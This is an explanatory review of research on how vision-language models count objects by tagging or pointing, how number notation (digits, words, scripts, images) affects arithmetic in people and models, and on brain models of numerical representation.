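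In one trial, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite looked at a photograph of 25 apples. It placed 24 tags, each on a different apple, missed one apple and answered 24. The answer matched the number of tags, so the model made its mistake while finding the apples, not while totaling the tags.

To sort such errors automatically, Jia and colleagues set a maximum distance for each image, equal to half the typical gap between neighbouring objects but never less than 15 pixels. They then paired tags with objects, one to one, keeping the total distance as small as possible. A paired tag is on target. An unpaired tag is a duplicate if it lies within the maximum distance of an object that already has a tag, and a phantom if it is farther than that from every object. An object without a tag counts as omitted.

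This audit can also reveal when a correct answer came from a faulty count. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 32 when asked directly about a photograph of 46 logs, and 46 after tagging them. Of its 46 tags, 44 were correct, one was a duplicate and one was not on a log. It missed two logs, but the two extra tags brought the total to 46.

### Which models benefit from tagging?

The table gives the percentage of exact answers without and with tags, on the 240 images given to every model. Pointing error is the typical distance between an on-target tag and the centre of its object, in thousandths of the image's shorter side. Bold figures mark changes whose 95% interval excludes zero.

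| Model | Pointing error | Dots | Photographs, 2–10 objects | Photographs, 8–80 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.6 | 100 → 94 | 89 → 87 | 52 → 45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 5.1 | **36 → 50** | 71 → 71 | 23 → 22 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 8.7 | 48 → 36 | **66 → 79** | 25 → 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.7 | 96 → 96 | 92 → 90 | 51 → 50 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 11.9 | **52 → 38** | 62 → 58 | 11 → 17 |
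| Grok 4.5 | 29.4 | **54 → 28** | 59 → 68 | 14 → 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 33.9 | 72 → 62 | 74 → 82 | 24 → 21 |
| Grok 4.20 | 34.1 | **66 → 50** | 74 → 76 | 22 → 19 |
| GPT-5 mini | 40.4 | **48 → 18** | 67 → 66 | 12 → 12 |

On photographs of 2 to 10 objects, tagging raised the scores of four models, but only Qwen3-VL-32B's gain, from 65.6% to 78.9%, was reliable. With nine models in the comparison, one such result could be luck. Qwen3-VL-32B was also tested on 90 more photographs of the same kind, where it gained about 6 percentage points, so the benefit is probably real but smaller than the gain in the table.

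On dots, the four models that pointed least precisely all lost accuracy, three of them reliably. On regular arrays, GPT-5 mini's typical tag counted as on target was 40 pixels from the dot's centre. The dots had a radius of 14 pixels, so even these tags usually missed them. When a tag lands too far from a dot, the audit records a phantom and an omission, even if the tag was meant for that dot. GPT-5 mini's high omission rate, 79 per 100 objects, is therefore poor evidence that it skipped those objects.

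Imprecise pointing can come from the coordinate format rather than from poor vision. In a pilot that asked for coordinates in pixels, Flash-Lite gave them on a scale of 0 to 1,000 instead. Every tag landed in the wrong place, and the model repeated the same points four times without correcting them. All the reported tests used the 0-to-1,000 scale, which may suit some models better than others. Pointing precision doesn't fully explain the results, since Qwen3-VL-8B pointed fairly well and still lost accuracy on dots.

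Jia and colleagues conclude that tagging mostly fails to improve accuracy, but the results are more encouraging on their larger set of 272 dot images, which only some of the models saw in full. Tagging raised Flash-Lite's accuracy from 53% to 74% and its counting range from 7 to 20 dots. Qwen3-VL-32B's accuracy rose from 61% to 68% and its range from 7 to 12. Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy stayed about level, but its range rose from 6 to 10. Beyond its counting range, however, Qwen3-VL-32B's failures became much worse, and its average error rose from 1.6 dots to 17.5 because it sometimes produced a runaway series of coordinates.

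Counting item by item did not reliably help or hurt any model on photographs of 8 to 80 objects. For every 100 objects in these photographs, Flash-Lite missed 38 and placed only about four duplicate tags. According to Jia and colleagues, children also lose their place more often than they count something twice. Flash-Lite checked its count with a second round of tags in 17% of trials, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 47%.

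### Does the answer come from the tags?

A model could estimate that there are 24 apples and then draw 24 tags to match. To test this, Jia and colleagues secretly removed one correct tag after the model's first round and renumbered the rest. If the model had placed 24 tags, 23 would remain. It might then tag the bare apple again, leave it untagged and answer 23, or answer 24 despite the missing tag.

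Gemini 3.7 Flash restored the missing tag in 84% of trials, Flash-Lite in 57% and GPT-5 mini in 33%. In most trials, the final answer matched the number of tags visible at the end. Jia and colleagues infer that the precise pointers read their answers off the tags.

That inference is weaker when the model restores the tag. If it goes from 23 tags back to 24 and answers 24, it may have read the tags or kept to its original estimate. Trials in which it doesn't restore the tag are more informative. On photographs of many objects, Qwen3-VL-8B restored the tag 15% of the time, but its answer matched the visible tags 98% of the time. It took its answer from the tags and seldom checked them against the picture.

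Gemini 3.7 Flash, by contrast, stopped early when the researchers let it place only one tag at a time. It left 68% of the dots untagged, although it had enough turns to tag them all, and still gave the right total for 85% of the images. It can't have read those totals off the tags. It probably counted in its hidden reasoning, as it may do when it answers directly.

Accuracy on different arrangements of dots is another clue to how a model reaches its answer. Children count regular rows more accurately than scattered items. With tags, Flash-Lite was right on 90% of regular arrays, 79% of random ones and 71% of clustered ones. Without tags the order was reversed, with 51% on regular arrays, 58% on random ones and 67% on clustered ones. Tagging therefore seems to have made Flash-Lite go through the dots in sequence, which is easier when they are in rows.

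### Does it matter where the count starts?

Jia and colleagues told four models to tag the same 68 arrays in reading order or in reverse, and ran each version twice to see how often the answer changed between identical runs.

| Model | Same total, same order | Same total, opposite orders |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 87% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 65% | 44% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 40% | 24% |
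| Qwen3-VL-8B | 65% | 13% |

Reversing the order made no difference to Gemini 3.7 Flash but often changed the other models' totals. This is partly because working backwards is harder, and it lowered Flash-Lite's accuracy from 60% to 47%. The researchers therefore also turned the images upside down and had the models tag the items in normal reading order. Flash-Lite's accuracy returned to its original level, but its totals for the upside-down and upright images differed about 10 percentage points more often than its totals from two identical runs.

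Children have a related difficulty. *The Relationship between the Order-Irrelevance Principle and Counting Skill* reports that a significant number of preschoolers could count a set in a new order but did not predict that they would get the same total. Their predictions test whether they understand that order doesn't matter, whereas the models had to produce the totals. A model could correctly predict that the totals should match and still miss different dots in each direction. Asking a model to predict the second total before it recounts would be closer to the children's test.

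### Asking for locations, or training a model to give them

Other researchers have had more success with simpler methods. In *Assessing the Visual Enumeration Abilities of Specialized Counting Architectures and Vision-Language Models*, Hou, Mi and colleagues (2025) compared three prompts on images of up to 40 objects. They asked the model for only a number, for a label for each object and a total, or for a box and a distinct label for every object.

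On computer-generated images of coloured solids, the third prompt clearly improved the results of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but not GPT-5. With the best prompt for each model and image set, Gemini had the highest exact accuracy on all three sets, at 80% on the solids, 51% on one collection of photographs and 4% on another. The third prompt made no significant difference on the second photograph collection, where Hou and colleagues found many of the reference answers questionable.

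The solids suited this method. They barely overlapped, and in many images they varied in colour and shape, so a model could easily give each one a different label. Budny and colleagues found a similar advantage for objects that could be distinguished in words. The prompt also followed Google's instructions for getting boxes from Gemini, which may have helped that model most. The models were asked only for positions, so software, rather than the model, may have counted the boxes.

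Jia and colleagues also used the first collection of photographs, for their images of 8 to 80 objects, and the two studies largely agree on it. Hou and colleagues found a small benefit for Gemini and none for Claude or GPT-5, while Jia and colleagues found no reliable benefit for any model. Much of the apparent conflict between the studies therefore comes from the coloured solids.

*SketchVLM* (Collins, Bolton and colleagues, 2026) also reports small gains in counting accuracy when models drew numbered markers on the image. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose from 93.0% to 94.5%, and GPT-5's from 72.0% to 75.4%. Gemini's markers were correctly placed 96% of the time, but GPT-5's only 51%, so GPT-5 must often have reached the right total without marking the right objects.

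A model can also learn to point to objects by writing their coordinates. In *Getting to the Point*, Alghisi, Rizzoli and colleagues (2026) trained four small open models on artificial images of one to nine objects. They trained one version of each model to give the total directly and another to point to every object first. They then tested the models on images of 10 to 18 objects.

| Percentage correct, 10–18 objects | Qwen2.5-VL 3B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 | InternVL3.5 |
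|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training, direct answer | 21 | 23 | 19 | 47 |
| No extra training, coordinates first | 3 | 14 | 9 | 24 |
| Trained to answer directly | 31 | 32 | 30 | 46 |
| Trained to give coordinates first | 19 | 46 | 72 | 97 |
| Same model, software counts the coordinates | 80 | 95 | 92 | 98 |

Asking an untrained model to point made it worse at counting, much as tagging did for the imprecise pointers. After training, all four models usually marked the right number of objects, even in sets up to twice as large as any in training. Qwen2.5-VL 7B marked the right number 95% of the time but stated it only 46% of the time. This looks like the naming failure that Pang and colleagues describe, although no training answer was above nine, so the model may instead have learned not to give higher numbers. InternVL3.5 had the same training and almost always stated the right total,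 so the failure isn't inevitable.

Pointing turns a visual problem into the easier one of counting items in a list. Once the coordinates are written out, the model hardly uses the image. When Alghisi and colleagues supplied the correct coordinates and replaced the image with a black one, accuracy changed by no more than about one percentage point. When they removed one of the coordinates, accuracy fell by at least 81 points, because the models didn't recover the missing object from the image.

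The content of the list also matters. In another version, where the models learned to write an "X" for each object instead of its coordinates, accuracy on the larger sets was 60 to 91 points lower. Unlike a row of identical Xs, coordinates record which objects the model has already counted. That record may explain why the models in the experiment by Jia and colleagues gained little from seeing their tags. Listing coordinates without seeing them drawn was at least as accurate as tagging in 11 of 15 comparisons.

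Training did not solve the problem for real photographs. When models with similar training on scenes of up to ten objects were tested on scenes with 11 to 20, counting the coordinates gave the right total only 16% to 34% of the time. Objects in these scenes could be stacked or partly hidden, so the models had more trouble finding them.

### Why written reasoning can fail on large sets

A model can also try to count by describing the image step by step, without giving coordinates. Jia and colleagues found that this raised Flash-Lite's accuracy on photographs of 8 to 80 objects from 23% to 41%, the largest reliable gain from any method they tried on those images. But it cut Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on dots from 52% to 22%. *Can Vision-Language Models Count?* (2025) also reports mixed results for versions of Qwen and Kimi-VL with built-in reasoning. These models often gave no usable number for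 larger sets.

Even Gemini 3.7 Flash did worse on very large sets when it wrote out its steps. Its counting range fell from 150 to 80, although the uncertainty intervals overlap. Jia and colleagues read its 30 written answers for images of 80 to 200 dots. In six, it tallied the dots row by row and was always right. In the other 24, it divided the image into regions, estimated the number in each and added the estimates. It was right in eight of these, and its totals were about seven too low on average. Half the images were near-regular grids, so the six row-by-row tallies may have come from images whose rows were easy to follow.

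Estimating parts of a set and adding the results removes only some of the error. Suppose a model splits 100 dots into four regions of 25, and its estimate for each has a standard deviation of 15%, or 3.75 dots. If the four errors are independent, the standard deviation of the total is 3.75 × √4 = 7.5 dots, compared with 15 for a single estimate of the whole set. But the chance of an exact answer rises only from about 3% to 5%. Any tendency to undercount does not cancel, so missing two dots in every region makes the total eight too low.

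The total is reliably exact only if each region has few enough dots for the model to count exactly. If that limit is four, 100 dots need at least 25 regions, and the model has to keep track of where each one begins and ends. A written description such as "upper left" records this much less precisely than a tag or a coordinate, so the model may count dots on a border twice or miss them. When a program cut photographs of 8 to 80 objects into four overlapping tiles for Flash-Lite, Jia and colleagues found that the model's exact accuracy fell to 3%, partly because it counted objects on the borders twice.

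More reasoning can still help on difficult photographs. In *DecoyCount*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,586 images that three leading models all miscounted. Turning on reasoning raised Qwen3.8's accuracy from 13% to 27%. A hint about how to count, such as ignoring reflections or printed numbers, raised GPT-6 Astra's accuracy from 43% to 65%. But hints helped much less on images where the models tended to estimate and the hint told them to count the objects one by one.

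## Does the way a number is written change what people and models can do with it?

People and models both do better with some notations than with others, even though a digit or a number word gives an exact quantity that nobody has to count or estimate. People add more slowly and slightly less accurately when the numbers are written as words. When numbers are given in an unfamiliar notation or a picture, models lose anywhere from almost none to most of their accuracy.

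### Adding in digits and in words

Campbell and Fugelsang (2001), in *Strategy choice for arithmetic verification*, asked 48 Canadian university students to judge whether simple additions were true or false. Half the equations used digits ("3 + 4 = 8") and half used words ("three + four = eight"). The numbers being added were between 2 and 9, and false answers were within 4 of the right one. Each student judged 288 equations and said after each one whether they had recognised it as right or wrong, remembered the answer, or calculated it, for example by counting on.

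The students took an average of 1,314 milliseconds with digits and 1,860 with words, about 42% longer. Their error rate was 5.5% with digits and 7.4% with words. Words slowed the students more on larger problems, adding 466 milliseconds when the product of the two numbers was 25 or less and 625 milliseconds when it was higher. Orrantia and colleagues list seven studies in which problem size mattered more with words than with digits, although later experiments have not always found this in average response times.

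The students also calculated the answer, rather than recalling it, on 41% of problems written in words but only 25% of those written in digits. Campbell and Fugelsang's explanation is that people rarely see sums written in words, so the equation looks unfamiliar and they are less likely to recall the answer. Metcalfe (2010) tested this idea in a doctoral thesis by having people practise some sums in words. After practising, people reported recalling answers more often for new sums made from the same words.

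The change of strategy explains only about 76 milliseconds of the 546-millisecond delay. Calculating took about 475 milliseconds longer than recognising or remembering, and words led students to calculate on about 16 more trials in every 100. The students must also have been slower to read the words, slower to retrieve or work out the answers, or both.

### Reading or calculating?

Psychologists disagree about whether notation affects anything beyond reading. In a view associated with Michael McCloskey, people convert digits and words into the same abstract code before they calculate, so words take longer to read but the calculation is the same. In the triple-code model, which has separate visual, verbal and magnitude codes, notation also slows people down before the calculation. Jamie Campbell argues that each notation has its own links to arithmetic facts, and that digits have stronger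 links because people practise with them more.

Campbell and Fugelsang's main evidence comes from comparing true and false equations. The delay caused by words grew by 212 milliseconds from small to large problems when the equation was true, but by only 106 when it was false. The students read the same kinds of words either way, so slower reading can't explain the difference. The researchers suggest that people can often reject a false equation before they finish working it out, so true equations give a fuller measure of how hard the arithmetic is.

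The error rates suggest another possibility, that notation may affect how students decide whether an equation is true as well as how they read it, but not necessarily how they add. With words, students wrongly rejected more true equations (6.3% instead of 2.8% for small problems, and 13.2% instead of 6.3% for large ones) but wrongly accepted slightly fewer false ones. We would expect this if unfamiliar-looking equations made them more inclined to answer "false", and they reported relying on recognition in about 40% of trials.

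A 2004 experiment by Campbell, Parker and Doetzel is harder to explain this way. According to *Arithmetic Memory Is Modality Specific*, people were slower and less accurate when adding odd numbers than even ones, and this difference was larger when the numbers were written as words. The same did not happen with multiplication. Reading "seven" should take equally long whichever operation follows, so the larger difference probably arose during the addition.

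Evidence from simple size comparisons better supports the view that people process a number's size in the same way however it is written. *Symbolic representations of infinity* cites a study by Pinel and colleagues in which people compared number words more slowly than digits, but the distance between the two numbers had a similar effect in both notations. This fits the idea that number words take longer to read but are then compared in the same way. The answer may depend on the task, and *Linguistic experiential priors account for notation-dependent numerical representations* notes that the field has no consensus.

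The structure of a notation can matter too. In French, 97 is *quatre-vingt-dix-sept*, or "four-twenty-ten-seven". *The relation between language and arithmetic in bilinguals* reports that German–French bilinguals working in French were less accurate on additions with numbers above 70 than below it, while in German the difference was not significant. Below 70 they were also less accurate in French than in German, but the gap was much smaller, so weaker French is unlikely to be the whole explanation. *Decade effects in mental addition* cites a study in which people's response times differed between Roman and ordinary numerals even for sums below ten.

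### Comparing numbers in different notations

*Cross-Format Integration of Auditory Number Words and Visual-Arabic Digits* describes an experiment by Lyons and colleagues in which people chose the larger of two quantities. Mixing digits with dots slowed them down, but mixing digits with written number words did not. This suggests that digits and number words are more closely linked to each other than to sets of objects.

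It is less certain that mixing digits with dots makes a task harder. The experiments in *Symbolic estrangement or symbolic integration of numerals with quantities* did not consistently find this effect, whether the pairs came in blocks or in random order. In *Electrophysiological Signatures of Numerosity Encoding in a Delayed Match-to-Sample Task*, people were faster and more accurate at matching a larger set of dots to a digit than to another set of dots. One reason may be that digits are easier to identify. In *The neural representation of Arabic digits in visual cortex*, people doing the same task in three formats were right 88% of the time with digits, 82% with number words and 70% with dots.

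Small language models can have great difficulty comparing numbers written in different notations. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) asked models questions such as "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" Seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters were right 50% to 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-4.1 scored 94%. When both numbers were in the same notation, the models made no errors.

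This test is somewhat different from the one people passed so easily, because adults read "seven" and "7" almost automatically, whereas 5.7 × 10² requires a small calculation. Two of the models ignored the values and nearly always chose the second number. Ordinary fine-tuning on this kind of question raised the open models' average from 57% to 92%, so most of the difficulty came from lack of training. Even before this training, probes could recover the right answer from the models' internal states. The earlier paper *Number Cookbook* (2024) found that the models of its time did worse as numbers changed from integers to decimals, fractions and scientific notation.

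### The same multiplication in five formats

In *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026) tested calculation in more formats. They generated 10,000 multiplication problems and gave each one to models as typed digits, as a picture and, where the model accepted sound, as speech. They also used versions with the numbers written as words, both typed and in pictures.

The paper measures difficulty by arithmetic load, which is the total number of digits multiplied by the number of non-zero digits. The problem 47 × 36 has four digits, all non-zero, so its load is 4 × 4 = 16. The problem 400 × 300 has six digits but only two non-zero ones, so its load is 6 × 2 = 12. Load is a rough stand-in for the number of steps. If a model had a 1% chance of error at each step, it would get about 61% of 50-step problems and 37% of 100-step problems right.

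For each model and format, Balter and colleagues fitted a curve that predicts accuracy from load C:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁C))

For Grok 4.20 with typed digits, β₀ is 8.11 and β₁ is −0.116. For a problem with a load of 60, which is slightly easier than multiplying two four-digit numbers without zeros, the sum in the exponent is 8.11 − 6.96 = 1.15, which gives an accuracy of 76%. With pictures of number words, the sum is 4.46 − 5.26 = −0.80, which gives an accuracy of 31%. The table gives the same calculation for every model with a fitted curve.

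| Predicted % correct at load 60 | Typed digits | Typed words | Pictured digits | Pictured words | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 80 | 79 | 75 | 52 | – |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 79 | 80 | 79 | 79 | – |
| Grok 4.20 | 76 | 66 | 54 | 31 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 28 | 29 | 29 | 32 |
| GPT-4o | 27 | 24 | 25 | 26 | 28 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 27 | 21 | 23 | 21 | – |

The speech result for GPT-4o comes from a separate audio version of the model. These figures are predictions from smooth curves fitted to the results, and the curve for number words shown to Grok as images explains only about 41% of the variation. Differences of two or three points mean little.

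Format makes almost no difference to Gemini 2.5 Flash or Qwen3-VL-235B, although one is much better at multiplication than the other, so insensitivity to format is not just a result of how good a model is at arithmetic. GPT-5.4 handles typed words and pictured digits nearly as well as typed digits, but its accuracy drops sharply when the words are in a picture. Grok's accuracy drops 10 points when the numbers are changed to words, 22 when they are changed to a picture, and 45 when both are changed, which is more than the two separate drops combined.

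The size of the gap also depends on how hard the problem is. At a load of 16, Grok's curves give an accuracy of 99.8% for typed digits and 95.5% for pictured words. At a load of 100, they give about 3% and 1%. The format matters most at loads in between, where the model can do the calculation but not reliably.

Balter and colleagues used matched perception checks to test whether models read the numbers correctly, separately from whether they could multiply them. The models were more than 99% accurate in every modality. If that held for Grok with number words shown as images at a load of 60, misreading could explain only about one point of its 45-point drop. However, the researchers report only an overall figure, which could hide more frequent misreadings of long number words.

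Gemini 3.1 Pro is not in the table because it made no mistakes in any modality up to a load of 100, the limit of the original test. It took over an hour per modality, while the other models took minutes, and it produced at least ten times as many output tokens. When Balter and colleagues raised the limit to 400, its accuracy began to fall at about 360, the load of multiplying 1632178320 by 5683473970. This suggests that a model can largely overcome the effect of format by writing out enough of its working, but we can't separate the effect of longer working from that of better training with only one model.

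### Unfamiliar digits

Number words differ from digits in length and structure, but writing a number in another script can change only the shapes of its digits. For example, the Devanagari numeral १७२९ has the same four digits in the same order as 1729. In *1,729 vs. १७२९*, Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) wrote 336 arithmetic problems in the usual digits and in 20 other scripts, with numbers of one to eight digits. They focused on four large models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B. All the problems were given as typed text, not images.

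When numbers weren't written in the usual digits, accuracy dropped by an average of 66% to 87%, depending on the model. Yet the models could usually read these numbers. When they were asked to translate the numbers into ordinary digits, their average accuracy ranged from 77% for Llama to 92% for Claude, and all four models translated every Devanagari, Bengali and Thai number correctly. People who didn't know Devanagari would also fail at first, but once they could translate the digits, they could do the sum as usual. The models often did not combine translating the digits with doing the sum.

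Some of the drop may come from the answer format. Reddy and colleagues required an exact match in a specified format, so a correct value in the wrong format did not count. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst on the arithmetic even though it identified the scripts 94% of the time. It also did unusually badly with ordinary digits when they had separators such as commas, so the answer format may have caused it particular trouble.

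The models also process unfamiliar digits in smaller pieces. GPT-4o can take "922436" as two tokens, "922" and "436". A tokenizer that has no token for a rare digit may split it into bytes, so one Devanagari digit could take up to three tokens and a six-digit number up to 18. The model must then combine several tokens to identify each digit before it can use the digit's position in the number.

Reddy and colleagues estimated the effect of this splitting with a regression that also included the script, the operation, the number of digits and the wording of the prompt. They left out Gemini and the five hardest scripts because accuracy was too low to analyse. Each extra token per digit reduced the odds of a correct answer by about 18%. Using Devanagari reduced the odds by about 86%, even after adjusting for tokens per digit. The way a number is split into tokens therefore explains only a small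 part of the drop in accuracy with an unfamiliar script.

Rarity in the training data doesn't fully explain the rest. In four large text collections, Devanagari accounted for 9.1% of digits and Kannada for only 0.2%, but their estimated penalties were almost the same. Perso-Arabic digits, the most common after the usual ones, had the smallest penalty, though. These percentages include digits used for any purpose, so a script could be common in dates or page numbers but rare in arithmetic.

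Telling the models which script they were reading did not help, but writing the operation in a language that uses the script helped. The largest gain came from also giving the models a list that matched each unfamiliar digit with the usual one. In the regression, the prompt with this list raised the odds of a correct answer by a factor of about 1.8, which makes up for less than half the penalty for even the easiest unfamiliar script.

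Changing only the punctuation also affected accuracy. The models did best with the American style, 922,436.38, and worst with 922.436,38, which is common in Europe and Latin America. Reddy and colleagues found that groups of digits separated by full stops often appear in training data as internet addresses, which involve no arithmetic. Two worked examples in the prompt raised accuracy by 20% to 60%.

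Commas can make addition easier for a model whose tokenizer takes three digits at a time from the left. Without commas, the tokenizer cuts 4359 into "435" and "9" but 922436 into "922" and "436", so the pieces don't line up by place value. The comma in 4,359 forces a cut after the 4, so "359" lines up with "436". Some models were at least as accurate with American-style commas as with no separators.

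The models in this study date from 2024 and 2025. A newer model that writes out more of its working might convert the digits first, which would remove most of the problem.

### When typed text becomes a picture

The modality gap is the difference in a model's accuracy between typed text and an image of the same content. *Reading, Not Thinking* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) measured it in seven models on seven benchmarks, including GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems that take two to eight steps to solve. The last column of the table shows the results when a model first transcribed the image and then received its own transcript as a new typed question.

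| GSM8K, % correct | Typed text | Picture | Own transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95.8 | 96.5 | 68.2 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 95.3 | 95.3 | 94.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 95.1 | 94.9 | 96.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.6 | 30.7 | 94.8 |
| InternVL3-8B | 78.0 | 42.5 | 87.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 19.5 | 24.8 | 20.2 |
| Pixtral-12B | 3.8 | 8.1 | 55.1 |

Qwen3-VL-8B scored 63 points lower when the problem was in a picture, but the drop disappeared when it worked from its own transcript, so it must have been able to read the picture. Across the benchmarks, its answers averaged 618 characters for typed text but only 32 for pictures, barely enough to state a result. Sun and colleagues conclude that images make models skip the working. In a sample of about 4,200 errors, calculation mistakes made up 11.1% of errors with typed text and 16.7% with images, while the shares of mistakes in reasoning and factual knowledge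 stayed about the same.

Pixtral's results support this explanation. The model solved 3.8% of the original typed problems but 55.1% when it worked from its own transcripts. A transcript can't contain more information than the original, so presenting the problems differently must have changed how the model solved them. Qwen2.5-VL-32B, by contrast, scored 94.9% when the instruction was inside the picture with the problem, but only 4.5% when the instruction was typed separately. Small changes to a prompt can therefore affect accuracy far more than switching from text to images.

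The best evidence comes from retraining. Sun and colleagues collected Qwen3-VL-8B's own correct solutions to typed problems, then trained the model to produce them when shown the same problems as pictures. They changed only the language part, not the vision encoder. Accuracy on pictured problems rose from 30.7% to 92.7%, so the vision encoder must already have supplied nearly everything the model needed.

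Some gaps do not come from missing steps. Font choice changed accuracy by up to 47 percentage points, and a font imitating handwriting lowered it the most. Lau, Nguyen and Low (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Enough*, also found a gap that they say answer length does not explain. They told models to reason through MATH-500, a set of 500 harder mathematics problems. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 75.5% on typed problems, 70.9% on pictures and 76.4% on its own transcripts.

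Lau and colleagues stress that when the model answered a picture problem incorrectly, it had read the problem correctly 92% of the time. That figure is less informative than it seems, because the model read 97% of all the problems correctly and would have failed about a quarter of them as typed text. The transcripts are better evidence, because accuracy on them was no lower than on the original text even though they contained the model's own reading errors.

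The two studies are compatible if there are two effects. A model's score can drop by 60 points when it skips the working, and a smaller loss of around 5 points can remain when it does reason. Recent models still show the smaller loss. Gemini 3.6 Flash, for example, fell from 95.9% to 93.8% on MATH-500 and from 82.0% to 77.8% on graduate-level science questions.

The gap also appears outside mathematics. *TwinICL* (2026) tested how well six models learned a task from examples in the prompt. With 16 examples, the models were 12 to 29 points more accurate when the inputs were text than when they were images. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) found that models could transcribe a passage from an image almost perfectly but still used it differently than when they received it as text.

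### Pictures of things instead of words

A picture of the word "apple" and a photograph of an apple both go through the vision encoder, but only the first contains text. *TokenSwap* (Hua, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) replaced words such as "cards" or "gas tank" in 1,516 multiple-choice questions with images of the things they named, about 4.6 per question. All 42 models tested did worse with the images, by an average of 19.6 percentage points. The drop ranged from 4.2 points for Gemini 3 Flash to 47.4 for InternVL2-8B.

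These figures are not directly comparable with those of Sun or Lau. When Hua and colleagues replaced the words with pictures of the same words, the gap was much smaller. Most of the loss therefore came from difficulty recognising what the images showed.

Some of the loss may also come from unclear images. Two people asked to pick the intended concept from four options were right 92% and 89% of the time. If mistakes were independent, people would misidentify at least one image in a question with 4.6 images about a third of the time or more. They might therefore also do worse on these questions, although one wrong image wouldn't always change the answer. The size of the gap also depends on how the questions were chosen. Hua and colleagues kept only questions that a filtering model answered correctly as text, and with a different filtering model, Gemini 3 Flash's gap rose from 4.2 to 7.7 points.

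Reasoning models had an average gap of 10.1 points, compared with 25.5 for the others. This fits the idea that models lose accuracy when they do too little reasoning. But asking ordinary models to reason step by step did not reliably help. It widened the gap by about 3 points for one version of Qwen3-VL and narrowed it by about as much for another. Versions of the same models with built-in reasoning had clearly smaller gaps, so the benefit seems to come from training rather than the prompt.

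### A shared cause, or only a shared direction?

Practice is the most plausible reason that number format affects both people and models. People recall answers more readily after practising with number words, and models improve greatly after training on mixed notations or pictured problems. How well either does arithmetic depends partly on the formats they have practised, as well as on knowing the method.

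Otherwise, the effects look different in people and models. When an unfamiliar notation makes recall harder, people change strategy and do more work to protect their accuracy. Students in Campbell and Fugelsang's study calculated more often and took 42% longer, but made only about two more errors per hundred problems. When a picture replaces text, the models with the largest gaps do less work and lose much of their accuracy, because they drop the strategy that would have protected it.

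Balter and colleagues also looked for changes of strategy by measuring how likely two Qwen models were to begin a solution with phrases from three different methods, including splitting a number into parts and rounding then correcting. Phrases for splitting were the most likely with both typed and pictured problems. The test measured the likelihood of opening words rather than the method the models used, and it did not compare digits with number words. It therefore gives no sign of a human-like change of method, but can't rule one out.

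Typed number words, the closest match to the human experiments, lowered most of the models' scores only slightly. At a load of 60, four of the six models in the table scored within about 3 points of their results with digits. In people, the effect appears even with sums such as "three + four". A strong model would make almost no mistakes on sums that small, so its accuracy would not reveal a similar effect.

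There is also no good evidence that models share the human interaction between notation and problem size. Grok's accuracy gap for pictured words grows from about 4 points at a load of 16 to 45 at a load of 60, but accuracy near 100% on the easier problems leaves little room for a gap there. The gap shrinks as problems get harder if it is measured by the odds of a correct answer, which allow for this limit.

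As with counting dots, the number of reasoning tokens could stand in for response time. Researchers could give a model the students' additions in digits and in words and record how many tokens it uses before answering. If it used more tokens for words than for digits, and the difference grew with the size of the problem, it would resemble people both in which notation is harder and in how problem size affects that difficulty.

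## Do a model's number formats share one internal representation?

People add digits faster than number words, and some models multiply typed numbers much better than pictured ones, but these differences don't show whether the formats share an internal representation. Neuroscientists have argued since the early 1990s about whether the formats share one in the brain. The question is easier to test in a model, because an experimenter can change part of its internal state and see how this affects its answers.

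### One code in the brain, or several?

The most influential account of how people represent number is Stanislas Dehaene's triple-code model of 1992. People use a visual code for written digits in multi-digit calculations. They use a verbal code, in the language areas of the left hemisphere, to count and to recall facts such as "three times four is twelve". They use a third code, for magnitude, to compare and estimate. Later work placed this code in the intraparietal sulcus, a fold near the top and back of each hemisphere. Only the magnitude code is independent of notation, so seven dots, "7" and "seven" should activate it the same way.

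If number formats share one internal representation, effects that depend on the size of a number should be the same in every format, and in people many are. People take longer to pick the larger of two numbers when the values are close, whether the numbers are digits or words. They also respond faster to small numbers with the left hand and to large ones with the right. One experiment found this left-right effect for digits, written words, spoken words and the patterns on dice.

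Cohen Kadosh and Walsh (2009), in *Numerical representation in the parietal lobes*, objected that most of this evidence comes from experiments that found no difference, which could mean that the experiments weren't sensitive enough. The smallest unit in a typical brain scan contains about 1.25 million neurons. Separate groups of neurons for digits and for words could lie side by side within it and look like one group.

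Adaptation experiments partly avoid this problem. Neurons respond less when a stimulus repeats, so if the response stays low after a change, the same neurons probably handle both stimuli. In 2007, Piazza and colleagues repeatedly showed people similar numbers (17 to 19, for example), as dots or as digits. They then showed a number that was close (20) or far (50), sometimes in the other format.

Researchers have read the results in opposite ways. *The Symbol Grounding Problem Revisited* stresses that the response stayed low after a close number even when the format changed, which suggests a shared code. Cohen Kadosh and Walsh stress that the recovery of the response still depended on format in both hemispheres. The two readings are compatible if adaptation carried over only partly between formats. Piazza and colleagues had themselves suggested that this could happen without a shared code,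 if separate groups of neurons for dots and digits were so closely connected that activity in one spread to the other.

Cohen Kadosh and Walsh also describe their own experiment, which used magnetic pulses to disturb the left intraparietal sulcus. People saw the digit 7 for 45 seconds, then judged whether two numbers looked the same. The pulses affected their judgements of digits, especially 7, but not of number words. When people saw number words first, the pattern reversed. This is better evidence for separate codes than a difference in brain activity, because the pulses changed what people did. But people were judging how the numbers looked, so the task may have favoured codes tied to appearance.

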